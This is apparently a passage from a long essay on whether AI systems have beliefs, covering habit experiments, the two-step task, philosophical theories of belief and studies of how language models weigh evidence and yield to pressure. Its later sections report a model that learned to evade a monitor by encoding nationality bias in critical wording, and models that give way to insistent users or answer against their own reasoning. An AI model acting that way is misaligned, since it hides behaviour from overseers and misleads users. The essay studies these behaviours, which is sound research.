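| | Before devaluation | Start of the test | After ten unrewarded presses |
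|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Computed value | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The cached value falls during the test because pressing no longer produces pellets. It would fall just as fast in a control rat that still liked the pellets, so the sign of a habit is that the two groups press equally often, even if both eventually stop.

The formulas also show why omission schedules are harder to interpret. Each unrewarded press lowers the cached value, so an agent with only cached values would eventually stop pressing too. The experimenter would then have to judge whether the agent had stopped slowly enough to suggest that it had only cached values. Devaluation avoids this problem because the two kinds of value differ from the first press of the test.

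Looking up a cached value is faster than computing one. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* bases a model on this difference and runs a simulated agent in the rat experiment. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it presses a lever and then goes to the food tray. After moderate or extensive training, the food is paired with poison and its value changes from 1 to −1. A simulation like this can show that switching between the two methods would explain rats' behaviour, but not that rats use them.

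It also shows that the test is easy to pass. A program of a few lines would respond correctly to devaluation if it stored the probability of getting a pellet separately from the pellet's value. Anyone who thinks such a program is too simple to have beliefs must require more than Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria, and could add the three markers.

### The difficulty of producing habits in people

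In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that they had produced habits in people in a laboratory. They trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues then failed five times to produce habits by longer training. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist, with 2 or 33 training trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and longer training made no significant difference. A version with unpleasant noises used up to 96 trials per signal and also produced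 no clear evidence of habits. In a third experiment, 43 people earned imaginary coins, and a "stock market crash" later made some of the coins costly to collect. They avoided these coins about equally well whether they had seen the relevant signal 32 or 160 times.

The other two experiments closely followed Tricomi's procedure. In New York, people with one day of training made an average of 1,897 presses and those with three days made 8,642, but devaluation reduced pressing to a similar extent in both groups. An attempt in Amsterdam also failed.

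Two other groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, later repeated the snack experiment and also found no effect of longer training. Most people in both conditions hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation, so the researchers concluded that one day of the task was enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full may want to take the food home, or may think that the experimenter expects her to keep earning it.

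They therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, and told students after training that one of the two would now lose them money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, including 40 of the 52 with three days of training and 31 of the 55 with one day. If anything, longer training made people more flexible. Students who disliked the devalued picture more, relative to the other one, changed their behaviour more. The researchers found a similar relationship in Pool's and Gera's data.

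This is strong evidence that a single day doesn't create habits in most people, but some persistent responses may not have been deliberate attempts to get the reward. The correlation between liking and behaviour was only 0.32 in the new experiment and lower in the older data, so other causes could have contributed, including some real habits.

Changing the link between actions and rewards has not made habits easier to find. Molinero and colleagues report that their version of this test did not detect habits in people. Time pressure works better. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded from habit when they had to answer very quickly, but the same people followed their goals when they had longer to prepare. Perhaps people form habits in the laboratory but can usually override them.

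*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports inducing habits without that kind of pressure. Participants trained on a game-like phone app in their daily lives, and those who trained for longer were less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged users were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards.

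Persistence after devaluation could therefore mean that a habit is strong, that the person's ability to act on her goals is weak, or that she still wants the reward. De Wit and colleagues think that weak goal-directed control may explain why people with compulsive disorders do badly on such tests. In their avoidance experiments, all the participants correctly reported which signal went with which response and outcome, so if any had failed the test, ignorance of those connections could not have been the reason.

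### The two-step task

Researchers often call learning from cached values "model-free", because it needs no model of what each action leads to, and call using computed values "model-based". Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011 to tell the two apart without devaluing any outcome.

In a common version, a player chooses between two rockets. Rocket A usually flies to the red planet, say 70% of the time, and otherwise to the blue one. Rocket B usually flies to the blue planet. On arrival, the player makes another choice and may win some money. The chances of winning change slowly, so she has to keep learning.

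Trials in which a rocket goes to its less usual planet distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose the player takes rocket A, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner raises the cached value of rocket A and becomes more likely to take it again. A model-based learner instead raises its estimate of the blue planet. If it previously valued both planets at 0.5 and now values blue at 0.6, rocket A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and rocket B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so it should switch to B. People typically show a mixture of the two patterns.

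Model-free learning in this sense may not be what produces habits. In an exploratory analysis of the phone-app study, people who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed after devaluation, while model-based learning was related to neither goal-directed nor habitual behavior. The finding needs confirmation, but it suggests that the two-step task is not a substitute for a devaluation test.

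In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next, on many rounds of the two-step task. They then fixed the network's weights and tested it on new rounds. The network still adapted its choices to its recent wins and losses. Although the training method was model-free, the network tended to choose as a model-based learner would after unusual transitions.

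This was possible because the network received its previous choices and rewards as inputs, and could keep track of them in its activity while its weights stayed the same. "Model-free" described how the researchers had adjusted the weights, not how the finished network chose. So a system trained by a simple rule does not necessarily act only from habit.

But the network may not have been planning either. It could have learned a fixed rule such as "after a win on blue, take rocket B", which would produce the right choices without predicting where the rocket would go. A researcher could test this by swapping the rockets' usual destinations and letting the network observe the new flights without winning or losing anything. A planner would change rockets immediately, while a network with the fixed rule would keep choosing B after a win on blue.

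### Language-model agents

Language models can also act as agents by issuing commands to other software and reading the results. It is unclear whether anyone has run a full devaluation test on a current agent of this kind, although several studies have examined related behaviour.

*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, switched the goals of agents that managed a simulated share portfolio, for example between maximising profits and minimising emissions. Switching goals resembles devaluation, because the agent has to stop pursuing something it pursued earlier. When goal switching was the only pressure on them, agents that had drifted from their assigned goal mostly stated a mixture of the two goals at the end. But the goal an agent states may not be what determines its actions, and Ben's case shows why the two need separate tests.

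*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing behaviour. It changes the layout of a grid that an agent must navigate, while keeping the difficulty the same, and checks whether the agent pursues its goal equally well. It also looks for information about the goal in the model's activations. The paper warns that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability to do the task rather than the goal. Failures can mislead in animals too, as Heyes and Dickinson's thirsty rats show. *AgentHabit* (2026) is less relevant than its title suggests, because it uses "habit" to mean any tendency that recurs across tasks, such as how thoroughly an agent checks its work.

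In a closer equivalent, researchers would train an agent further, rewarding it for using one tool to fetch weather reports and another to fetch traffic reports. They would then make one kind of report worthless and see which tool the agent used when neither tool gave it any feedback. By varying the amount of training, they could also find out whether repetition made the agent less flexible, as it does in rats.

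The hard part would be devaluing the reports. If the researchers announced in the prompt that weather reports were now worthless, an agent that avoided the weather tool might be treating the announcement as an instruction. They could instead train the model on documents that explained why the reports had lost their value but never mentioned the tool. To avoid the tool, the agent would then have to connect the reports' loss of value with what it had learned about how to get them.

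## Arguments over applying the criteria to artificial systems

If an agent stopped using the weather tool once weather reports became worthless, that would not show that it had beliefs, since a program of a few lines could pass the same test. The three markers look more demanding, but philosophers proposed them to classify the mental states of people like Ben and Juliet, who certainly have beliefs. It is unclear what the markers can show about a system that may have none.

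### Can a system pass and still have no beliefs?

Madva holds that form-sensitivity is necessary but not sufficient for belief. A theorem prover, a program that derives what follows from statements in a logical notation, illustrates how much may be missing. Given "If the bridge is closed, the bus uses the tunnel" and "The bridge is closed", it derives that the bus uses the tunnel. If the second statement is instead "The bridge is not closed", it does not derive that conclusion. It treats "A and B" and "B and A" alike. Within its notation, it is more reliably form-sensitive than any person, and it can combine any statements, even on different subjects. But it derives conclusions from false premises in the same way as from true ones, and it cannot give up a premise.

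A city's traffic database might list each bridge as "open" or "closed". Sensors and inspectors send reports, and a program changes an entry whenever a more reliable report contradicts it. The program revises entries at once, as Gendler thought a believer should, but it cannot infer anything from them.

An engineer could join the two programs so that the database supplies the premises and the prover withdraws every conclusion that depended on an entry as soon as the entry changes. This combined traffic program would have all three markers, at least for statements about bridges and buses, yet most people would hesitate to say that it believes anything. They might disagree about why. Some might say that it has no desires and does nothing with its conclusions, or that the word "bridge" means something only to the engineers. Others would say that its subject matter is too narrow, or that it has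 no conscious experience. Each of these answers leads to a different view of language models.

The traffic program is a counterexample to Madva's suggestion that evidence-sensitivity and inferential promiscuity may together be enough for belief, if he meant it to apply to any system, but he probably didn't. He prefaced it with "perhaps" while discussing why some philosophers count implicit attitudes as beliefs, and that debate is about human minds. He also takes no position on what abilities an agent needs before transitions between its states can occur. So the suggestion is best read as a claim about which of a believer's states are beliefs.

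Someone could try to save the broader reading by making the test for inferential promiscuity stricter, for instance by requiring a belief to combine readily with desires and intentions as well as with other beliefs. The traffic program has no desires, so its entries would fail. But a researcher cannot check whether a state combines with a system's desires without first deciding whether the system has any. She can start with things Ben obviously believes and wants and infer his other mental states from those, but there are no agreed beliefs or desires to start from in a machine.

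### Representations and dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) say that on nearly every theory, beliefs and desires involve some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They therefore ask separately whether language models have each of these.

They consider five conditions philosophers have placed on representation. An internal state may have to carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in transitions that resemble ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and owe its role to a process of selection such as evolution. They argue that language models meet all five, with training taking the place of evolution. Unlike random mutation, training adjusts a model's weights in whichever direction reduces its errors, but they think both evolution and training can give a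 state a function, and so make it possible for the state to malfunction.

Some of these conditions are easy to meet. The traffic program's entries, for example, carry information and affect its output. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, and claim only that language models meet them to a higher degree. Inference is the most important of the three markers here, because one condition requires representations to interact in ways that make sense given what they represent.

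They are much less sure about action, mainly because a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. A system that pursues a goal only under some phrasings is hard to credit with that goal. This instability is also a problem for form-sensitivity. If a model's answer about the bridge depends on how a user words the question, the model is responding differently to the same thought, which Madva's same-similar condition rules out.

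Agents that write software provide some evidence on the other side. They break a large task into parts, run tests and change the plan when something fails, and it is natural to describe this behavior by saying what they believe about the code and what they are trying to do. But users set their goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions together produce a coherent set of desires. They leave the question of action open.

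### Predicting behaviour or looking inside

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system's goals are whatever its actions tend to promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. They do not require any particular kind of internal state. An observer works out the goals and beliefs together by finding the combination that best explains the system's behaviour as rational. The markers matter on this view because rational agents respond to evidence, draw conclusions and distinguish a claim from its denial. Occasional failures make little difference, but if failures are common, attributing beliefs no longer helps the observer predict what the system will do.

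One objection is that a language model does too little to have beliefs, since it only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that we would not hesitate to say that a person who acted only by writing had beliefs and desires.

A more serious worry is that interpretationism attributes beliefs too freely. Dennett was willing to say that a chess computer wants to win and has beliefs about how to do it. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that these "beliefs" concern only the game and combine only with one another, whereas a language model has belief-like states on almost every subject people write about. He suspects that the language model is therefore more like us than the chess computer is. This makes inferential promiscuity, the capacity of beliefs to combine with beliefs on other subjects in reasoning, the most important marker. But if the traffic program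 lacked beliefs only because it is narrow, an engineer could give it beliefs by adding more databases, and there is no obvious point at which it would start to have them. Shevlin can accept this because he suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including responsiveness to evidence and inferential promiscuity.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend AI belief more boldly. As Millière and Buckner (2026) summarise their argument in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, we can reliably recognise when someone is answering a question, and we say, literally, that language models answer questions. Answering requires beliefs and intentions, so we are justified in attributing those to the models too. An opponent can object that we would also say the traffic program answers questions if it took phone calls about bridges. In that case, either the program has beliefs or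 "answer" has an ordinary sense that does not require them.

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine, known as Blockhead, that converses by looking up each reply in a gigantic table of possible conversations. It could pass any test based on conversation without drawing any inferences. Many people conclude that how a system produces its behaviour matters as well as the behaviour itself. Language models are not literally Blockheads. Millière and Buckner note that the models produce text that was not in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. So Blockhead is a problem for a purely behavioural theory of belief, but it doesn't show that language models lack beliefs.

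Representationalists do look inside a system for beliefs, which Jerry Fodor took to be internal representations that play a particular role in the system. He also thought that such representations have parts that a thinker can rearrange, so anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. Form-sensitivity is therefore central to this view, and it matters how a system achieves it. A model that continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" may have learned only a link between those words, whereas the rule that takes us from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B" works the same way whatever A and B are about. A representationalist would want evidence that a model uses rules of this kind and that its representations affect its output in the right way. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four standards for identifying such representations.

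Some theories of this type base their criteria for belief on human psychology. Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn hold that people acquire beliefs automatically, that contrary evidence makes a believer feel bad, and that beliefs grow stronger over time if nothing disturbs them. Shevlin thinks it unlikely that language models meet these conditions, but he doubts that this settles whether they have beliefs. He compares belief to vision. All vertebrate eyes detect light with one type of cell, whereas the eyes of some insects and molluscs use another. Someone studying vertebrate vision would treat the vertebrate cell as essential, but someone studying animal vision in general would not. Similarly, a correct theory of human belief may be the wrong one for deciding whether anything else has beliefs.

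### Schwitzgebel's "belief*"

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues that belief depends on what a person is disposed to do, feel and infer, not on the machinery that produces these dispositions. He imagines an alien that recoils at an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except perhaps as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He says the alien believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, however different its insides are from ours. He adds that if we reserved the word "belief" for creatures with human machinery, we would soon want another word for what we share with the alien, and that word would be more useful.

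On his view, conscious experience is part of the pattern. Someone who calls the dungarees hideous but feels secret delight on seeing them is not a straightforward believer, and a system with no experiences at all could only be an in-between case. Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. He therefore defines "belief*", written with an asterisk, which is belief without any commitment to consciousness. Roughly, a language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if:

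- it consistently says so when someone asks;
- it often relies on the claim when another question depends on it;
- it rarely denies the claim or anything that plainly follows from it, and rarely professes ignorance;
- it commonly draws a relevant conclusion, or gets ready to, when the claim and its other beliefs* plainly imply one;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence.

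The definition includes versions of all three markers, but only as parts of a pattern that can be more or less complete. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models probably met its conditions for widely known facts, such as the capital of France, but not in general. One model at the time contradicted itself within a single answer about which element is two places to the right of manganese.

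He also describes a robot that helps a nurse. If somebody secretly moves the pills, the robot will go to the old drawer at pill time, and we can usefully explain this by saying that it thinks the pills are there. He predicts that people will stop using the asterisk and that the meaning of "belief" will change to fit this usage.

If the traffic program could reply in English, it would probably qualify as having some beliefs* about bridges. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since he recommends attributing belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. Researchers can also investigate belief* without first settling what consciousness is. But attributing belief* to the robot leaves open whether it believes in the full sense, as the nurse does.

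### Text prediction and role-play

Some sceptics say that a language model only predicts the next word, and so cannot have beliefs. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy". Developers also fine-tune chatbots for other purposes, and what a system was trained to do does not fully describe what it now does. Shevlin adds that descriptions at different levels can be true together. We can describe how a person senses temperature in terms of what the ability is for, how she compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or which nerves carry the signals. A complete description of her nerves would not show that she lacked beliefs. Representing the world might even help a model predict text. For example, representing some physics would help it predict the next word of a physics textbook. These replies show that text prediction is compatible with belief, but not that it produces belief.

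Another sceptical argument is that a system can manipulate words without understanding them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to imitate one of the islanders. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus cannot understand this message, because it has no way to connect the words to things on land. A sceptic of this kind would not accept any of the three markers as evidence of belief, since the traffic program passes by manipulating symbols and would pass even if they meant nothing.

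Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, so a model trained on that writing is indirectly connected to them. A capable enough system could also form hypotheses about what produced the text, much as scientists do about things too small to see. Many current models also take in images. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus example.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then talk about its beliefs as we talk about Hamlet's, without meaning it literally. They avoid strong claims about what lies behind the performance, but others might say that there is only role-play and no beliefs. Shevlin objects that role-play normally requires a player. When an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own beliefs and intentions explain the performance, so comparing a chatbot to an actor seems to imply that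 it has such mental states too.

A sceptic could instead compare the model to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story or picture after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result can make sense even though nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits early language models, which drifted from one voice to another, but not chatbots that keep up a consistent character, take in new information and cooperate with others. That consistency needs an explanation, but it isn't obvious that only an actor could explain it, because training on many examples of the same character might produce it too.

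### Why imitation weakens the tests

Language models learn from a huge amount of writing in which people change their minds when they see evidence, draw conclusions and correct one another. A model that does the same in a test may only be reproducing a pattern from that writing. This explanation doesn't apply to a rat that stops pressing the lever, because rats don't learn from text.

The problem is worst for what models say about themselves. Shevlin argues that we should expect a model trained on human writing to describe thoughts and feelings, whether or not it has any, because people write about theirs all the time. Such reports can also be plainly false. When the AI company Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a vending business in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Shevlin thinks this argument is stronger than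 the one about text prediction, because it offers a different explanation of why the behaviour exists. In the text-prediction argument, sceptics treated two descriptions of the same process as rivals.

Defenders of AI belief can reply that we also judge other people's beliefs by their behaviour, and that people also learn to talk about belief by listening to others. If a friend's word is good evidence that she expects rain, it seems unfair to ignore a model's. But Shevlin points out that people acquire their concepts through long bodily engagement with the world and with one another. We also know that a friend has a brain like ours, which supports our reading of her behaviour. With a model, we have to rely much more heavily on behaviour.

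A better reply for the defenders is that imitation may explain how a system acquired an ability without explaining what the ability now is. A child may learn sums by copying her teacher and end up able to do new ones. So imitation is a poor explanation of success with unfamiliar material, though a good one of success on questions whose answers the training text could supply. Millière and Buckner therefore recommend tests with new items and careful controls, along with studies of the internal mechanisms behind a model's answers. If a model handled new material as well as people do, an interpretationist would see no remaining difference between imitating a believer and being one, but a representationalist would still want to examine the model's internal mechanisms.

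### Which thing would be the believer?

When people say that "the model" believes something, they could mean its weights, one running instance (the processing in a single conversation) or a persona (the character the model presents, such as a helpful assistant). A belief attributed to one of these may not fit the others. Suppose developers finished training a model before Ben's bridge closed. If a user asks about the bridge, the model's answer is that it is open. The user then pastes in the closure notice, and for the rest of that conversation the model's answers describe the bridge as closed and include detours. In a new conversation, its answer is again that the bridge is open. If someone prompts it to write as a ferryman from an earlier century, the character may say that there is no bridge.

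The running instance responds to the notice immediately, but the weights do not change. Helton argues that people can believe only what they are able to revise, which seems to imply that the weights contain no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply by distinguishing dispositional beliefs, which a person has even while asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the time. In a language model, the weights would store the dispositional representations and the activations would be the occurrent ones. They conclude that a model can still have occurrent beliefs under Helton's argument, because its activations change with the evidence in the context.

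They add that people forget things too. But people usually forget only some of what they have learned, whereas a new conversation usually starts with nothing from the previous one. Developers can retrain the weights, but it is doubtful that this meets Helton's condition, because other people do it to the model. Similarly, if a surgeon could change a patient's opinions, it wouldn't follow that the patient could revise them.

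The information in a model's weights meets the inference criterion better than the evidence criterion, because it is available in every conversation and can combine with whatever a user brings up. The closure notice can also combine with that information and the user's input, but only within one conversation. Two instances could rely on contradictory claims indefinitely, with no way to discover the conflict. Shevlin notes that some products store memories for each user, which extends the reach of a correction from one conversation to one account.

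Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent. An instance playing chess would want to win and have no interest in poetry, while another instance would write poems. Differences between conversations would then not count against the model having beliefs, because separate agents can disagree. But like Marley-Payne's task-relative beliefs, the suggestion needs a limit, or a defender could explain away any inconsistency by adding another agent. It also does not address contradictions within a single conversation.

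Personas also make test results harder to interpret. A model might write a story in which a ferryman learns that engineers are planning a bridge, changes his mind about his future and draws sensible conclusions. The character would respond to evidence and reason well, but this would not show whether the model took the story to be true. A researcher who finds that "the model" passes a test needs to say whether she tested the information in the weights, the use of a claim in one conversation, or a character.

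### When would a false statement be a lie?

To lie is to say something that one believes to be false, so calling a model's statement a lie means attributing a belief to the model. Strategic deception requires even more, since Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers currently lack the clear examples needed to test a deception detector, because labelling an example requires claims about what the model believes and wants.

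Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the simpler explanation seems more plausible. It is harder to tell with a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. Smith and colleagues say this could be a plan to conceal something or a reflex, but they think a reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

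A model that contradicts itself is not necessarily lying, because a prompt may have changed what it believes. If it says a bridge is closed, then says it is open after a user tells it the bridge reopened this morning, it may simply be mistaken. So we should be careful with another suggestion from Goldstein and Levinstein, that a model's inconsistent answers might hide stable beliefs and a constant aim, such as pleasing the user. This is possible, but without separate evidence of what the model believes, researchers could use any set of contradictory answers to support a hidden belief.

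For a statement to be a lie, the speaker must also be the one who holds the belief it contradicts. If a model's weights store the information that a bridge is open, and a character in a story the model writes says that it is closed, no one has lied.

A less demanding standard may be enough for many practical purposes. Shevlin notes that courts often apply workable tests without settling deep questions, such as whether people have free will. He thinks it could be right to call a model's behaviour deceit if the label describes a pattern that is stable across contexts. On that approach, a court might need to establish only belief*. Developers can address some harmful behaviour without deciding whether a model has beliefs. Smith and colleagues give the example of flattery, which developers can measure and reduce directly.

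### Does belief give a system moral status?

Goldstein and Levinstein mention an influential theory that a being's life goes well or badly depending on whether its desires are satisfied, and they add that harm may also require consciousness. If the theory is right, belief by itself matters very little to whether a being can be harmed. Deleting an entry from the traffic program would harm nobody, even if the entry were a belief, because the program has no desires. And if harm requires consciousness, no number of beliefs* would be enough to make a system capable of being harmed. Schwitzgebel expects people to go on caring about consciousness even after "belief" has lost its connection with it, but they will need other words to talk about it.

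Interpretationists cannot separate belief from desire so easily, because on their theory neither makes sense without the other. If they say that a chatbot believes the bridge is closed, they must also say that it has desires, and the desire theory then implies that it might be possible to harm the chatbot. One way to resist this conclusion is to set a stricter standard for what counts as a desire. Millière and Buckner report Butlin's view that a system with desires must use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most AI agents don't meet this standard because designers specify their goals. Employees also take on goals set by others, but usually because of other things they want, such as a salary. It is an open question whether a chatbot plays chess or writes poems for a similar reason.

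If a chatbot has desires that matter morally, we would need to know which thing has them. If each conversation is a separate agent, users of a popular chatbot create and end huge numbers of agents every day. If the weights are the agent, closing a conversation doesn't end the agent, but retraining the weights might change what it wants.

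## Tests of how language models respond to evidence and pressure

Someone whose beliefs respond to evidence changes her mind when she gets a good reason to, but not just because somebody keeps insisting. A test of whether a model responds to evidence has to check for both, because a model that agrees with everything would pass a test that only gave it good reasons, and a model that never changes its answer would pass one that only contradicted it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore distinguishes pressure messages, which express disagreement but add no information ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"), from evidence messages, which add something relevant, such as a note from a reference work. The paper warns that training a model out of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with its user, may also make it worse at changing its answer for good reasons.

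A user's disagreement can be evidence. If a user who is a pharmacist says that a dose is wrong, the model has some reason to reconsider, because pharmacists usually know. Repeating the claim five times adds hardly any evidence, so it should have little further effect. *BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy while allowing for a rational response to what the user has said, using the rules of probability as the standard. It also measures how far sycophancy takes a model away from the change those rules require.

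### How many observations is a belief worth?

A model can also change its answer for a good reason but by the wrong amount. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this with coin tosses, for which the right amount is known exactly. Someone who starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss this probability of landing heads:

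p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

After one head in two tosses, the predicted chance of heads is 2/4, or 0.5. After twenty heads in forty tosses, it is 21/42, which is also 0.5. If the next toss is a head, the first prediction rises to 3/5 = 0.60 but the second only to 22/43 = 0.51, because the second rests on more evidence. Li and colleagues call what a belief currently predicts its "content", and the number of new observations it is worth its "weight".

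To measure weight, they told a model about some earlier tosses, added new ones (usually sixteen) and asked for its estimate. They repeated this with different proportions of heads and fitted the equation

p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here π is the proportion of heads in the old tosses and κ the proportion in the new ones. The number a shows how strongly the answer still depends on the old tosses, S shows how strongly it depends on the new ones, and c is a constant. If m is the number of new tosses, the weight is

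w = m × a/S

For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 16 × 64/16 = 64. If a model's answer depended equally on the old and new proportions, its 64 old tosses would count only as much as 16 new ones.

Sometimes the model saw the old tosses as a list of all the outcomes, and sometimes only as a summary, such as "27 heads and 37 tails". An ideal reasoner would treat the two alike, since the order of the tosses reveals nothing about the coin. Li and colleagues tested nine models whose weights are public, with between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. Across the nine, 64 observations were worth between 20 and 53 as a list, and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The question mattered too. The researchers asked either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely the next toss was to be heads, which should make no difference.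 These are the results for five of the models (the number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters):

| What 64 observations were worth | List, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
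| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

An ideal reasoner would have 64 in every cell. The largest models came no closer to it than the smallest.

The researchers also made a comparison that didn't need the equation. They took cases in which a list and a summary had led a model to almost the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In another, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary. Only one model's estimate moved about the same distance in both cases.

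Li and colleagues suggest that these models work out each answer afresh from the text in the context, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind it. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 observations were then worth 58 to 67 observations in either form. The models sometimes miscounted a long list, and their answers then nearly always followed the wrong count. Qwen3.8-27B followed the wrong count in 179 of the 183 cases where the wrong and correct counts led to different answers.

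They also used a technique called steering, which changes a model's activations directly, to make some models predict what they would have predicted from a different list. In two small models, sixteen new tosses removed most of this change, but an irrelevant passage of the same length about a library left it in place. One would expect this if the model had no text supporting the changed prediction to go back to. But in Qwen3.8-27B the change lasted about as well as one produced by a real list, so this explanation may not hold for every model design.

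The models generally moved towards the new evidence, which meets the weakest of Marley-Payne's four conditions, that a belief must be sensitive to some evidence. But how far they moved depended on factors unrelated to the coin. People also weigh evidence poorly. Li and colleagues cite work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky showing that people's confidence depends more on how strongly the evidence points one way than on how much of it there is. But a person who reads too much into four heads in five tosses still has a belief about the coin.

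Some commercial models did much better. Gemini 4 Argon weighted 64 observations as if there were 58 to 64 of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 as if there were 66, whether they came as a list or a summary. GPT-6 Sol gave a list about the right weight, 67 to 72, but a summary only 39 to 49. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned before almost every answer, because users cannot switch this off, so it may have been using written counts as well. Gemini 4 Argon reasoned first on only 5% of the prompts. Language models therefore don't all seem bound to weigh evidence differently depending on its form. However, all these tests used coin tosses described in the context, and they don't show how firmly a model holds what it learned in training.

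### Giving way to a user who insists

Responding well to evidence also means keeping an answer when no new evidence arrives, and many models do this badly. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of models' answers, while asserting something false changed 15 to 34%. Even o3, a reasoning model that did best when nobody argued with it, gave in to pressure in 18% of trials. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a DeepSeek model kept only 57 to 69% of its correct answers, depending on how the user questioned them.

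These rates are changing quickly. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested sixty models in nine scenes in which a user pushes for something, and newer models held their position more often than older ones. How models held their position, for example by warning the user or offering an alternative, depended on which company had made them. This suggests that firmness under pressure depends a good deal on each company's training. Firmness that comes from training is no less real, since people also learn from their upbringing when to stand their ground.

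A model that changes its answer when a user objects may not simply be giving way. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) points out that the user may be disputing the answer, the grounds for it or the model's right to give advice at all. An experiment in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) can't separate the effect of pressure from a correct response to the evidence. When a user insisted on a claim and the evidence was neutral, gpt-oss became 41 percentage points more likely to decline to answer and Qwen3.5 became 21 points more likely, while Gemma hardly changed. The insistent message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so a model that replied that it couldn't confirm it may have been responding correctly to the evidence.

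One way around the problem is to remove the user's disapproval. In *Who Flips?* (2026), a model writes an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session, the same model or another one answers the question, and if it answers correctly, the researchers show it the argument. A model that then switches to the wrong answer has responded to reasons but failed to see that they were bad, which is a different weakness from yielding to "Are you sure?".

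*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined conversations in which users kept pushing reasoning models towards a wrong answer. When the models good at reasoning gave way, the most common pattern was that their written reasoning stayed correct throughout and reached the right option, but their final answer was wrong. If an accountant worked out the correct total but reported the figure her boss wanted, we would not say that she had changed her mind. This comparison may give the models too much credit, since their written reasoning might have little influence on their answers. Still, we can't use a count of changed answers to measure how often a model's beliefs changed, if it has any.

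### Does a model have any fixed points?

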